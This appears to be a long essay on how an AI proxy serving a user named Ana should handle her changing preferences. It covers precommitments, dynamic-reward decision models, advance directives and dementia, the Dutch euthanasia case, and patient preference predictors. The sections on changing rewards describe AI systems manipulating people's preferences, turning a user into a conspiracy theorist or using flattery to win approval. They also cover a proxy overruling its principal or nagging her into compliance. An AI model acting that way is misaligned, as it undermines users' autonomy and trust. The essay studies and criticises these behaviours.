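A *precommitment*, also called a Ulysses contract, is an instruction meant to bind the principal's later self. Most standing instructions are not precommitments. Ana's January order is one only if she meant it to override her later requests.

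The case for honouring precommitments is that people often know their own weaknesses. Someone who gambles at night may live much better with a proxy that refuses to move money after 10 p.m. If proxies could never refuse an order, this person would lose a useful way of running their own life. But the person who gives the later order usually knows more and has to live with the result. Ana, for example, couldn't have known in January what her blood tests would show in March.

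People also seem reluctant to bind themselves. Yan had participants without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. When the agent asked, they often agreed, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions it carried out. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who set no rules and approved or refused every action.

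Since this was a simulation with an assigned task, some participants may not have minded the extra actions. Still, the result suggests that a proxy shouldn't read an ordinary instruction as a precommitment, because people mostly decline the chance to settle a matter in advance. It also suggests that a "yes" to the proxy's prompt is weaker evidence of what Ana wants than an order she gives unprompted.

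An earlier instruction should probably override a present order only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Ana gave it with capacity and said that it should hold against her own later requests.
2. She described the situation in advance, such as ordering cake after ten at night, and that situation has now arisen.
3. There is some reason to think that her judgment is clouded, apart from the fact that she has changed her mind.
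4. The proxy only delays her. She can repeal the instruction at a calmer time, and she can dismiss the proxy whenever she likes.
5. Waiting will do little harm compared with the lapse she wanted to prevent.

The Russian's precommitment fails because he is calm and lucid, and because the document does not let him revoke it. His wife could treat his change of mind as proof that he can no longer think clearly, a possibility Parfit mentions and sets aside. A proxy that reasoned this way would never release anyone from a precommitment.

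Even with these conditions, somebody has to decide whether Ana's judgment is clouded. If the proxy decides, it has power over her, because a service she pays for would be telling her that she doesn't really want what she is asking for. The company behind it might also profit from a particular answer. For example, the proxy might respond to a request to cancel her subscription by reminding her how committed she once was. Ana can reduce the danger by choosing tests that require no judgment about her state of mind, such as the time of day or the size of a payment, and by naming a friend who can overrule the proxy.

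That doesn't remove the objection entirely. While the proxy refuses her, it has power over her that she agreed to only in the past. This is tolerable for cakes, because the delay lasts until morning and she can walk to the shop. It would be much harder to defend in a proxy that controlled all her money.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

The views discussed so far let one self's preferences decide. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person facing a decision should instead act like a group whose members are their past, present and future selves, each with a say. Pettigrew explains in a later essay of the same title that the book came after a long personal struggle over whether to adopt a child. In such a decision, someone's current values might favour staying childless, while the values they would have as a parent might favour adopting.

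Each self gives every possible outcome o a utility, a number for how good that self considers it, and the group's utility is the weighted average:

U(o) = w₁u_past(o) + w₂u_present(o) + w₃u_future(o), where the weights add up to 1.

The person then picks the option with the highest expected group utility, using their current beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

Suppose Ana is thinking of cancelling her monthly gift to charity and spending the money on her grandson. Her past self rates keeping the gift at 10 and cancelling it at 0. Her present self rates them at 4 and 6, and her future self will probably rate them at 3 and 7. If the past, present and future weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, keeping the gift scores 2 + 2 + 0.9 = 4.9 and cancelling it scores 0 + 3 + 2.1 = 5.1, so she should cancel. If the past and future weights are swapped, keeping the gift scores 5.6 and cancelling it scores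 4.4, so she should keep it.

The main criticism is that these numbers may not share a common scale. Perhaps Ana used to feel everything more strongly, and her old 10 is worth 12 on her present scale. With the original weights, keeping the gift would then score 5.3 and win. Carroll and colleagues note that it is contested whether we can compare utilities between one person's selves, just as it is between different people.

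A further problem is that a proxy using this method to decide whether to obey Ana would itself supply the forecast of her future self and probably the weights, so slightly different guesses could lead it to overrule her. Pettigrew's proposal is about how people should make their own decisions, which makes it a weak basis for overruling Ana. It makes more sense for the proxy to help her use it, for instance by reminding her why she chose the charity.

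### When rewards change

Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem. A Markov decision process, a standard model of how an AI agent makes choices, consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. In the standard model, the reward function never changes.

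A *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" that the person might be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person, when in cognitive state θ, assigns to the agent taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′.
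- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.

In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the person's next reward parameters, θ′, depend on the agent's action, a, so the agent can change the person as well as the world. The person may judge the same action differently before and after the change. If no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*, and no policy is correct until someone decides which of those reward functions counts.

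In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In that state, he rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. After being influenced, he rates being shown them at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100.

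The *real-time reward* objective scores each action by the reward function Bob has at the time, Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The *initial reward* objective uses the reward function he started with throughout, Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Over three steps, starting with natural Bob, the totals are:

| Policy | Real-time reward | All steps scored by natural Bob | All steps scored by influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
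| Show conspiracies every time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |
| Do nothing | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | −300 |

A system that maximises real-time reward will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It would have left him alone over two steps, because influencing him would have earned 0 and doing nothing 20. By the third step, influencing him earns more in total than doing nothing. The reward at each step depends on Bob's preferences at that time, so the system gains by making him easier to please.

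The initial reward objective protects natural Bob, since his own scores favour doing nothing by 30 to −300. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracies and try to draw him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more conspiracies.

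Acting on a person's initial preferences can also make them miserable later. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he rates his life at −10 per step.

This doesn't mean that Ana's proxy should ignore her latest order. The argument for following her latest wish covers only what the proxy should do once she has given an order. But if developers train the proxy to maximise her approval over time, it has an incentive to manipulate her, because it can gain more approval by influencing what she orders.

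### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives on a few small examples. Each one either encouraged undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that the system often could do nothing.

Final reward means judging everything by the preferences the person has at the end. In Bob's case, this rewards manipulation even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery may already have influenced them. A system that judges by the preferences the person would have had without it still turns Derek into a poet. A system that looks only one step ahead serves clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but loses the reader's trust later. Privileging one "correct" self works well if the designer picks the right self, but the designer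 still has to work out which self that is.

The two most cautious objectives avoid these results. One maximises real-time reward but forbids the system from changing how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed. The other, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every possible self likes it at least as much as doing nothing. It also rules out any policy that the system could improve for one self without making another worse off. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves consider staying stuck the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's case, ParetoUD allows only inaction.

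Inaction isn't always what people would want. Carroll and colleagues describe another case with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. If it does, she becomes energised and wants nudges, even on days when she is tired. Many people would accept the nudge but not the conspiracies, yet any formula that uses only the numbers would treat the two cases the same way.

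Adding up real-time scores can even favour an action that no self wants. Suppose a person's original self gives 5 to the system doing nothing and 0 to it influencing them, while their influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both selves prefer that the system do nothing, which scores 15 over three steps. But influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self gives higher scores to everything. Adding the scores treats the two selves' numbers as comparable, which is also the weak point of Pettigrew's average.

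In these toy examples, the system knows exactly how the person will change, but a real proxy would know much less. That makes the result more worrying, because learning more about Ana's preferences wouldn't settle which of them to serve. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Extensions since 2024

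Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* builds on this framework but changes the goal. They think designers should regulate how a system affects the development of a person's preferences, instead of choosing which of the person's selves to satisfy. That development should be coherent and well informed, within limits that prevent manipulation. The person should endorse it on reflection, and it should leave them more able to act for themselves.

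For Ana, this means asking how she came to want the cake and whether she would approve of that process. This is a better question than which Ana to obey, but it still requires the kind of moral judgment that Carroll and colleagues couldn't eliminate, because Influenced Bob might sincerely endorse everything that happened to him.

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, modelled whole populations with personal assistants and found that an assistant can hold people back even if it never tries to persuade them of anything new. In their model, a user's values V move towards E, the values that suit current conditions, at a rate w. They also move towards M, the assistant's picture of the user, at a rate α. The assistant updates M towards V at a rate λ. If we leave out friends and random exploration and treat time as continuous, this gives

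dV/dt = w(E − V) + α(M − V) and dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v. In the long run, V and M move at the same speed, so the second equation gives V − M = v/λ. Substituting this into the first gives

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, α is 0 and the user lags behind by v/w. With α = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the lag is nine times as large. If the assistant learns faster, with λ = 0.8, the lag is only twice what it is without an assistant.

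People in the model also rely more on an assistant that agrees with them, so the person and the assistant can keep agreeing while both fall behind their surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They suggest reducing the assistant's influence and speeding up its learning whenever the user is out of step with their surroundings. But the assistant would need a way to measure that mismatch, and the model assumes that the surroundings are changing for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that strong attachment to old values could protect people if society changed for the worse. Their results come from equations and simulations, so we don't yet know how large the effect is in real users. It seems safer for an assistant to learn quickly from what people say than to loosen their attachment to their values because society has moved on.

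### Ana's new order

When Ana asks for a cake in March, her proxy should normally buy it. It could first mention that she stopped cakes in January because of her blood sugar, and ask whether she wants just this one or wants them back in the weekly shop. She can answer in a few seconds. The reminder makes sure she knows she is going against her earlier instruction, and the proxy learns from her answer whether she is making an exception or withdrawing it.

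If a woman told her proxy in January to refuse late-night requests, and she now asks it at eleven at night to order a cake, the proxy can hold the order until morning and tell her so. If she still wants the cake at breakfast, the proxy should buy it.

The proxy should be more careful if it helped change her mind, perhaps by showing her offers from a bakery or by telling her last week that her blood sugar was probably nothing to worry about. It should tell her about its part in the change before it places the order, and suggest that she check with her doctor. It shouldn't count her agreement with its own suggestions as new evidence of what she wants.

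The stakes matter too. If the order were to send $20,000 to a new investment, it would be worth asking her again the next day, because people's answers to hard questions vary and she might never get the money back.

One reminder about her blood sugar is enough when she asks for the cake. If the proxy kept bringing it up until she gave in, it would be overruling her as much as if it had refused.

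## Loss of capacity and the authority of advance directives

Ana can replace her January order about cakes because she is capable of deciding what to eat. If she develops dementia, she may keep giving orders to her proxy, and some will contradict things she wrote while she was well. Her newest order no longer automatically overrides earlier ones, because she may lack the capacity to give it.

### How doctors and courts assess capacity

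According to *The Limits of Advance Directives in Maintaining Autonomy* (Kollisch, Santulli and Bernat, 2021), a person with capacity must understand the options and their risks and benefits, appreciate their own condition, state a clear and consistent choice, and explain the reasons for it. In the United States, clinicians assess capacity, but only a court can declare someone legally incompetent. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats capacity as specific to each decision. According to the British magazine *The Psychologist*, the Act also presumes that people have capacity unless there is evidence that they don't.

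A diagnosis of dementia therefore settles very little, and people with mild dementia often keep enough capacity to write a directive.

Capacity can also fluctuate. Some people with bipolar disorder sign a Ulysses contract with their psychiatrist, consenting while well to treatment that they would probably refuse during a manic episode. Unlike the Russian nobleman, who was lucid when he asked to be released, a patient in acute mania may be unable to make the decision. The patient can also cancel the contract after recovering. Kollisch and colleagues note that such contracts remain untested in dementia, where nobody recovers enough to review what they signed.

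### The usual order of standards

An *advance directive* is a statement, made with capacity, about how someone wants to be treated after losing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the orthodox legal view as a ranking. Whoever decides for the patient, such as a relative or someone with a power of attorney, should work down this list:

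1. If the patient left a directive that covers the situation, follow it.
2. Otherwise, use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided if they had capacity, going by their past choices and values.
3. If nobody knows enough about those, or the patient never had capacity, do what is in the patient's best interests.

The argument for following advance directives is that we let competent people make medical decisions we think are bad for them, so we should keep respecting their earlier decisions after they lose capacity.

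A note in a proxy's memory may not qualify as a directive. In England, a valid refusal of life-prolonging treatment must be in writing, specify the treatments and circumstances, and state that it applies even if it shortens the person's life. An adult with capacity must sign it in front of a witness, who also signs. If Ana once typed "no machines, please" into her proxy's settings, her note would meet almost none of these conditions, but it would still be useful evidence for substituted judgment.

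Courts first developed the ranking for patients who had lost consciousness, such as those in a persistent vegetative state. These patients have no present wishes that could conflict with their earlier ones, but someone with dementia may have many.

### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, seemed to read her mystery novel in random order, and apparently couldn't remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has a life-threatening illness doctors could easily cure.

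Dworkin thinks that the doctors should let her die. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, reconstructs two arguments, one from Margo's autonomy and one from her own good. The first runs roughly as follows:

1. We respect people's choices in order to protect their ability to live by their own sense of what is important.
2. Margo has lost that ability, so her present wishes don't exercise it.
3. She last exercised it on this subject when she signed the directive.
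4. Respecting her autonomy therefore means following the directive.

This is *precedent autonomy*, the authority of a person's earlier competent decisions over their later, incapacitated life.

An alternative to the first premise is that we respect people's choices because they usually know best what is good for them. On that view, Margo's directive would carry little weight if she had guessed wrong about dementia. Dworkin rejects this view because we let people smoke even when we are fairly sure they are harming themselves.

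The second argument depends on two kinds of interests. A person's *experiential interests* are in having good experiences, such as the pleasure Margo gets from painting. Their *critical interests* are in the things they value coming about, such as their children doing well.

1. What is best for someone depends mainly on their critical interests, because these reflect their judgment about what makes their life good.
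2. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, but she still has the critical interests she formed earlier.
3. One of them was to avoid living with dementia.
4. Letting her die is therefore better for her, even though she is enjoying herself.

If both arguments succeed, respecting Margo does not conflict with doing what is good for her. But the arguments apply only after a drastic loss of capacity. Dworkin accepts that someone who can't make a complex medical decision may still be running their own life, and in that case their present interests count fully.

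### Objections and replies

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. Margo's earlier wishes may have been important to her, but she no longer holds them, so satisfying them can't do her any good. Dworkin agrees about experiential interests, since there is no point in giving an adult the dolls she wanted when she was six. But he thinks critical interests are different. If a sailor loved a wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies.

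Dresser also doubts that the two kinds of interests are so distinct, because many people take life one day at a time and have no grand plan that dementia could spoil. This seems right, but people who take the trouble to sign a directive about dementia are less likely to live this way.

Dresser also objects that when Margo signed, she couldn't have known how dementia would feel to her or what treatments would exist by the time she had it. The philosopher Emily Walsh adds that dementia is a transformative experience, like becoming a parent. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, answer that people can learn a good deal by watching relatives with dementia and talking to people in its early stages. They add that some people sign for reasons other than fear of suffering. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, for example, writes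 that the prospect of happily watching the Teletubbies would be the culmination of the horror for him.

That reply works for den Hartogh, because learning that people with dementia can be happy would not reveal a mistake in his reasoning, but it doesn't work for someone who refused treatment only because she expected to be miserable. If she turns out to be content, her directive rests on a mistake, and the people deciding for her need to know why she signed it.

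People who start using a wheelchair often find that life is better than they feared. Wijsbek and Nys think that adapting in this way involves looking at one's situation and revising one's values, which severe dementia makes impossible. On their view, Margo hasn't adapted to her dementia or rejected her old values, because she can no longer consider them.

A more radical objection is that the woman who signed the directive no longer exists. On the psychological view of identity that Parfit's Russian case drew on, so little may connect the two Margos that the earlier one has no more right to decide for the present one than a stranger would. But Wijsbek and Nys point out that we naturally say that *she* has changed, and they argue that a human being persists as a living organism, whatever happens to her memory. If the present Margo were a new individual, she would also have no claim to the first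 Margo's savings or husband, which would be odd. The philosopher Jeff McMahan offers a milder version of the objection, in which Margo is the same individual but has weaker reasons to care about her distant past self. He still thinks her earlier wishes should take priority in a case like hers, partly because he doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in living on.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's second premise. Living by one's values takes two abilities, having values and working out how to act on them, and Alzheimer's disease often destroys the second long before the first. A woman who can't plan a visit may still think that her family matters, believe she is right to think so, and feel worse about herself when she lets them down. These are signs of valuing something, not merely wanting it. Jaworska concludes that such a woman's present values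 should guide her care, while other people do the planning. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin goes further and thinks that we should protect a person's choices for as long as they can make any.

Carter suggests Dworkin could reply that we wouldn't treat values someone expresses under a powerful hallucinogen as genuinely theirs. On this account, values are authentic only if they belong to a person's coherent life story, and dementia cuts Margo off from hers. But Carter thinks this standard is too demanding, because people often abandon old ambitions without becoming inauthentic.

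Carter proposes looking for authentic preferences, meaning those from which the patient wouldn't feel deeply alienated if she could reflect on them. Carter imagines this reflection being done by Margo as she is now, with dementia, rather than by the woman who signed the directive. Since the present Margo is steadily content, Carter infers that she would endorse her contentment and that the doctors should treat her. The case of a delirious Jehovah's Witness who begs for a blood transfusion is different, because he will recover and be horrified to have received it.

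But if Margo regained the ability to reflect on her whole life, she might also regain her old dread. Carter grants that this is conceivable but thinks nobody should attribute to Margo a worry she shows no sign of having. That seems hasty, because her contentment is weak evidence of what she would conclude if she could understand the question and think about it.

Carter's method is useful even to someone who rejects the theory, because it examines the reasons behind a directive one by one. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation because she didn't want to live with dementia, and also because resuscitation seldom works and can break a frail person's ribs. Her happiness casts doubt on the first reason but not on the second, so her doctors should still follow the refusal.

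### The Dutch euthanasia case

Margo's directive is imaginary, but in 2016 the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends faced a real one. Her patient was a 74-year-old woman whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs. Cornel. Alzheimer's disease had killed two of her brothers and her mother, who spent her last twelve years in a nursing home. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs. Cornel wrote a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was "still passably conscious". She added that she definitely did not want to go into an institution for people with dementia.

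In 2015, when her family doctor was still sure she had capacity, she replaced the part about her home and consciousness with "when I deem the time is right". This made the directive harder to apply, because by the time she needed a nursing home she could no longer judge when the time was right. She may have changed it because a doctor had told her that the Dutch medical association required patients to confirm their wish just before euthanasia.

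Mrs. Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016, against her expressed will. She roamed the corridors at night looking for her husband, hit and bit staff, and cried a lot. She told the nurses an average of twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether she should help her die, Mrs. Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs. Cornel never said yes.

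After consulting two independent physicians, the care team and the family, Arends went ahead in April. She put a sedative in Mrs. Cornel's coffee without telling her what was about to happen. During the injection, Mrs. Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law laid her back down. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

The authorities disagreed about almost every part of this. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) reports that the regional review committee found the directive ambiguous and thought Mrs. Cornel might have been resisting. A medical disciplinary court gave Arends a warning, ruling that a directive for something so grave must leave no room for interpretation. At Arends's criminal trial, prosecutors argued that Mrs. Cornel might have changed her mind (Associated Press, 2020). The district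 court acquitted Arends in 2019. It read the directive in light of Mrs. Cornel's many conversations with her doctors and family, and held that the law didn't require her to confirm a wish she could no longer understand.

The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal and set out general rules. The patient must have specifically requested euthanasia for the situation in which advanced dementia leaves them unable to express their will. Doctors may interpret the request using other evidence of what the patient intended. They must find that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and they have reason to consult two independent physicians instead of one. The patient's words or behaviour may also rule out euthanasia if they show that the patient isn't in the condition the request describes. The law firm VBK, in *Hoge Raad spreekt zich uit* (2020), takes this to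 cover clear statements or consistent behaviour that contradict the request.

These rules wouldn't permit euthanasia for a contented Margo, since she isn't suffering. Asscher and van de Vathorst think a directive should morally prevail even then. But 220 Dutch doctors announced in newspaper advertisements before the trial that they would never perform euthanasia on someone unaware of it. Wijsbek and Nys support the ruling but distinguish requests for euthanasia from refusals of treatment. In their view, nobody has a right to be killed, so a doctor who refuses euthanasia doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, but one who treats a patient against their will always does.

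Mrs. Cornel's answers to Arends are hard to interpret. If she was too confused for her "no" to withdraw the directive, she was also too confused for her twenty daily statements to count as a request. Even if her words had no authority, they and her crying were still evidence of her distress, which nobody involved doubted. The case for Arends is strongest here, because the directive and the patient's present suffering favoured the same decision.

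Such cases are rare. According to *No (true) right to die*, six Dutch patients with advanced dementia received euthanasia on the basis of a directive in 2022, compared with 282 people with dementia who could still request it themselves. In *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, Coers, Ronde and colleagues (2026) interviewed people involved in 14 cases, half of which ended in euthanasia. Families and doctors sometimes disagreed about whether a patient was suffering. One wife remembered being told that her husband still danced, but she described falls, incontinence and nights of anguished shouting.

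### How stable treatment preferences are

In a *Reaction* to the ruling, the Dutch Bishops' Conference (2020) questioned whether a declaration signed years earlier still expresses what a patient wants. Mrs. Cornel had renewed hers about a year before she died, but many people never renew theirs.

The largest study of people with directives found that their end-of-life preferences were mostly stable. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed 4,463 members of the Dutch right-to-die society and 1,263 members of a Christian patients' association for six years. Every 18 months, they asked members whether they had been through a major event, such as an illness or a death in the family, and whether it had changed their preferences. Each time, between 96.8% and 98.1% of those who answered reported no change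 or a stronger preference.

However, people may not notice or remember that their views have shifted, and studies that compare answers given at different times find more change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. One typical study, *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues), asked 104 patients whether they preferred life-prolonging or comfort care. A month later, 81% gave the same answer, and 32% changed their answer at least once during follow-up of up to three months.

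Some of this instability probably comes from people answering inconsistently. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after any change, and among the better studies, each additional assessment raised the share of unstable patients by about 7 percentage points. Suppose that nobody changes their mind, but everyone gives their usual answer only 90% of the time. With two assessments, 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 18% of people will appear to have changed. With seven, it is 1 − (0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷) = 52%, which is also about 7 points per additional assessment. The match is partly luck, since 90% is only an illustration. Some changes were real, though, because several studies linked them to a hospital stay, low mood or how well patients understood their prognosis.

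The stability of preferences also depends on what people are asked about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they placed on being comfortable stayed the same for 86% of them, compared with only 61% for extending life. Healthier people's preferences may be more stable. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada had the same preferences after 18 months.

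All these people could still answer questionnaires, so the studies can't show whether preferences stay the same after people lose capacity. They do suggest that Ana's proxy should ask her to review her directive, especially any part about staying alive, after a hospital stay or a serious diagnosis.

### What to settle while Ana is well

The proxy can prevent some conflicts by helping Ana write a better directive. It should ask for her reasons, because "I don't want to be a burden" and "I'm afraid of pain" may lead to different decisions later. It should also ask what she wants to happen if she contradicts the directive once she has dementia. Kollisch and colleagues describe the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, a form that lets people choose whether to have their instructions followed regardless or to have their representative decide based on current circumstances. Dresser would still object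 that Ana is deciding without knowing what dementia is like, but Ana's choice would make clear what she meant.

Ana should also talk to her doctor. Of the right-to-die society members who answered every questionnaire, only 42% had discussed their directive with their general practitioner in six years. Such conversations helped the Dutch court interpret Mrs. Cornel's wording. The proxy should record them, along with the date of each version of the directive and any medical note on Ana's capacity at the time. In two of the 14 cases that Coers and colleagues studied, the patient seemed to have signed after losing capacity.

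### When Ana contradicts her directive

Suppose Ana, now 78 and with moderate dementia, gets pneumonia. In her directive, she refused hospital treatment for infections once she could no longer recognise her grandson, and she can no longer recognise him. She tells her proxy that she feels awful and wants to go to hospital.

The proxy should call for help immediately. It should send the directive to the doctors and to whoever has authority to decide for her, along with her exact words and the time she said them. It shouldn't tell them that she refuses treatment or that she has changed her mind, because either summary would decide the question for them. If she is usually clearer in the mornings, it should mention that too, since she may have enough capacity then to decide for herself, in which case the directive doesn't apply.

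While the doctors and her representative work this out, it would usually be better to treat her, because they can stop antibiotics later but can't reverse her death. But if the directive is valid, every day of treatment is something she refused, and temporary treatment could easily become permanent because nobody wants to end it. The proxy can help by reminding the people responsible that they still have to decide.

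The proxy also orders Ana's food, which raises a similar problem. Some people sign directives refusing to be fed once they have advanced dementia. Kollisch and colleagues found no American law that requires caregivers to withhold food because of such a directive, and many states require care homes to provide adequate nutrition. If Ana had signed such a directive and now asked for soup, the proxy should order the soup and tell her representative about the conflict. If the proxy cancelled her groceries instead, it would carry out a highly disputed kind of directive without any person having decided to do so.

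### Why the proxy shouldn't judge capacity alone

A proxy may notice Ana's decline before anyone else, because it has years of her messages and payments, while her doctor might see her for fifteen minutes every few months. These records make the proxy a good source of evidence, but they don't qualify it to judge whether she still has capacity.

If proxies tried to detect when their principals had lost capacity, most of their alarms would probably be false. Suppose ten of 1,000 principals lack the capacity for a particular decision, and the proxies correctly flag nine of them. If they also wrongly flag 5% of the other 990, that makes about 50 false alarms, so roughly six out of seven flagged people could decide for themselves. Proxies that stopped obeying everyone they flagged would do far more harm than proxies that asked a person to check.

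The proxy also can't do much of the assessment. It can ask Ana to explain her choice, but a mistyped reply might come from confusion, a new pair of glasses or a urinary infection, and only an examination would distinguish them. Even doctors who sit with the patient find the assessment hard. One doctor Coers and colleagues interviewed described a patient who couldn't reflect at the level the formal test required but spent all day writing "dead" and "gone" on scraps of paper.

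Circular reasoning is a risk here too, as it was with the Russian's wife. If the proxy took an out-of-character request as proof that Ana was no longer competent, it would always follow its own model of her. She would have to prove to the software that she was competent before she could correct it.

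## Predicting what an incapacitated person would choose

Ana's directive covers infections, but she could lose capacity in a way it doesn't mention, such as a stroke that leaves her unable to swallow. Whoever decides about a feeding tube would then have to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a normative claim (the decision ought to match the answer). Several research groups want software to help answer the counterfactual question.

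### How well relatives predict

The review *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), the usual starting point, pooled 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. A surrogate decides for the patient and is usually a relative. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient would want in hypothetical illnesses 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

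Relatives' 68% accuracy is better than chance, since a coin would get about 50% on a yes-or-no question. Supporters of prediction software sometimes describe it as no better than chance, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* does. Still, we can't infer from the 68% how much relatives know about the individual. If 70% of patients would refuse some treatment, a stranger who always answered "refuse" would be right 70% of the time. Nobody could reach 100% either, because patients change their answers. In the study of advanced cancer described earlier, only 81% gave the same answer a month later.

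### From population averages to one person's text

The idea of predicting patients' preferences by computer goes back to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it into a formal proposal called the *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about what they would want in various medical situations, and record characteristics such as their age, religion and education. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient would most likely want, based on the answers of people with similar characteristics.

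*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that shows why Rid and Wendler's predictor might not be enough. S, a 26-year-old married woman, is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The predictor could estimate what most women like S would want, but S might want something different.

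Earp and colleagues therefore propose a *personalized patient preference predictor*, or P4, built from one person's own text. It would work like this:

1. The developers collect text by or about the patient, ideally with permission that the patient gave in advance. It could include emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. Relatives could answer questions too.
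2. They fine-tune a language model on it, which means training an existing model further so that its output reflects this person's views. They can give medical material more weight by running the model through it more times.
3. Once the patient has lost capacity, doctors or relatives describe the situation and ask the model what the patient would want.
4. The model predicts which treatment the patient would choose, how they would want others to make the decision (with how much family involvement, for instance), and how certain they would be.
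5. The surrogate decides what to do with the prediction.

Earp and colleagues want the P4 to fit into existing law at first, so a relative with legal authority could also decline to use it. Rid and Wendler had considered stronger roles for their predictor. It could be a discussion aid, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that applies unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). Some ethicists would go further and let a predictor replace the family if it proved more accurate. Patients might mind this less than expected. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% still gave priority to family involvement after hearing that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

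### What the prototypes can do

The best-tested prototype uses survey answers instead of someone's writing, so it isn't a P4 in the original sense. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third used more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier published a critique of the P4.

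Language models have done about as well when given a person's answers to similar questions. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 used a sample of someone's choices between treatments to predict the rest with 70.5% accuracy. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may benefit more from the extra answers.

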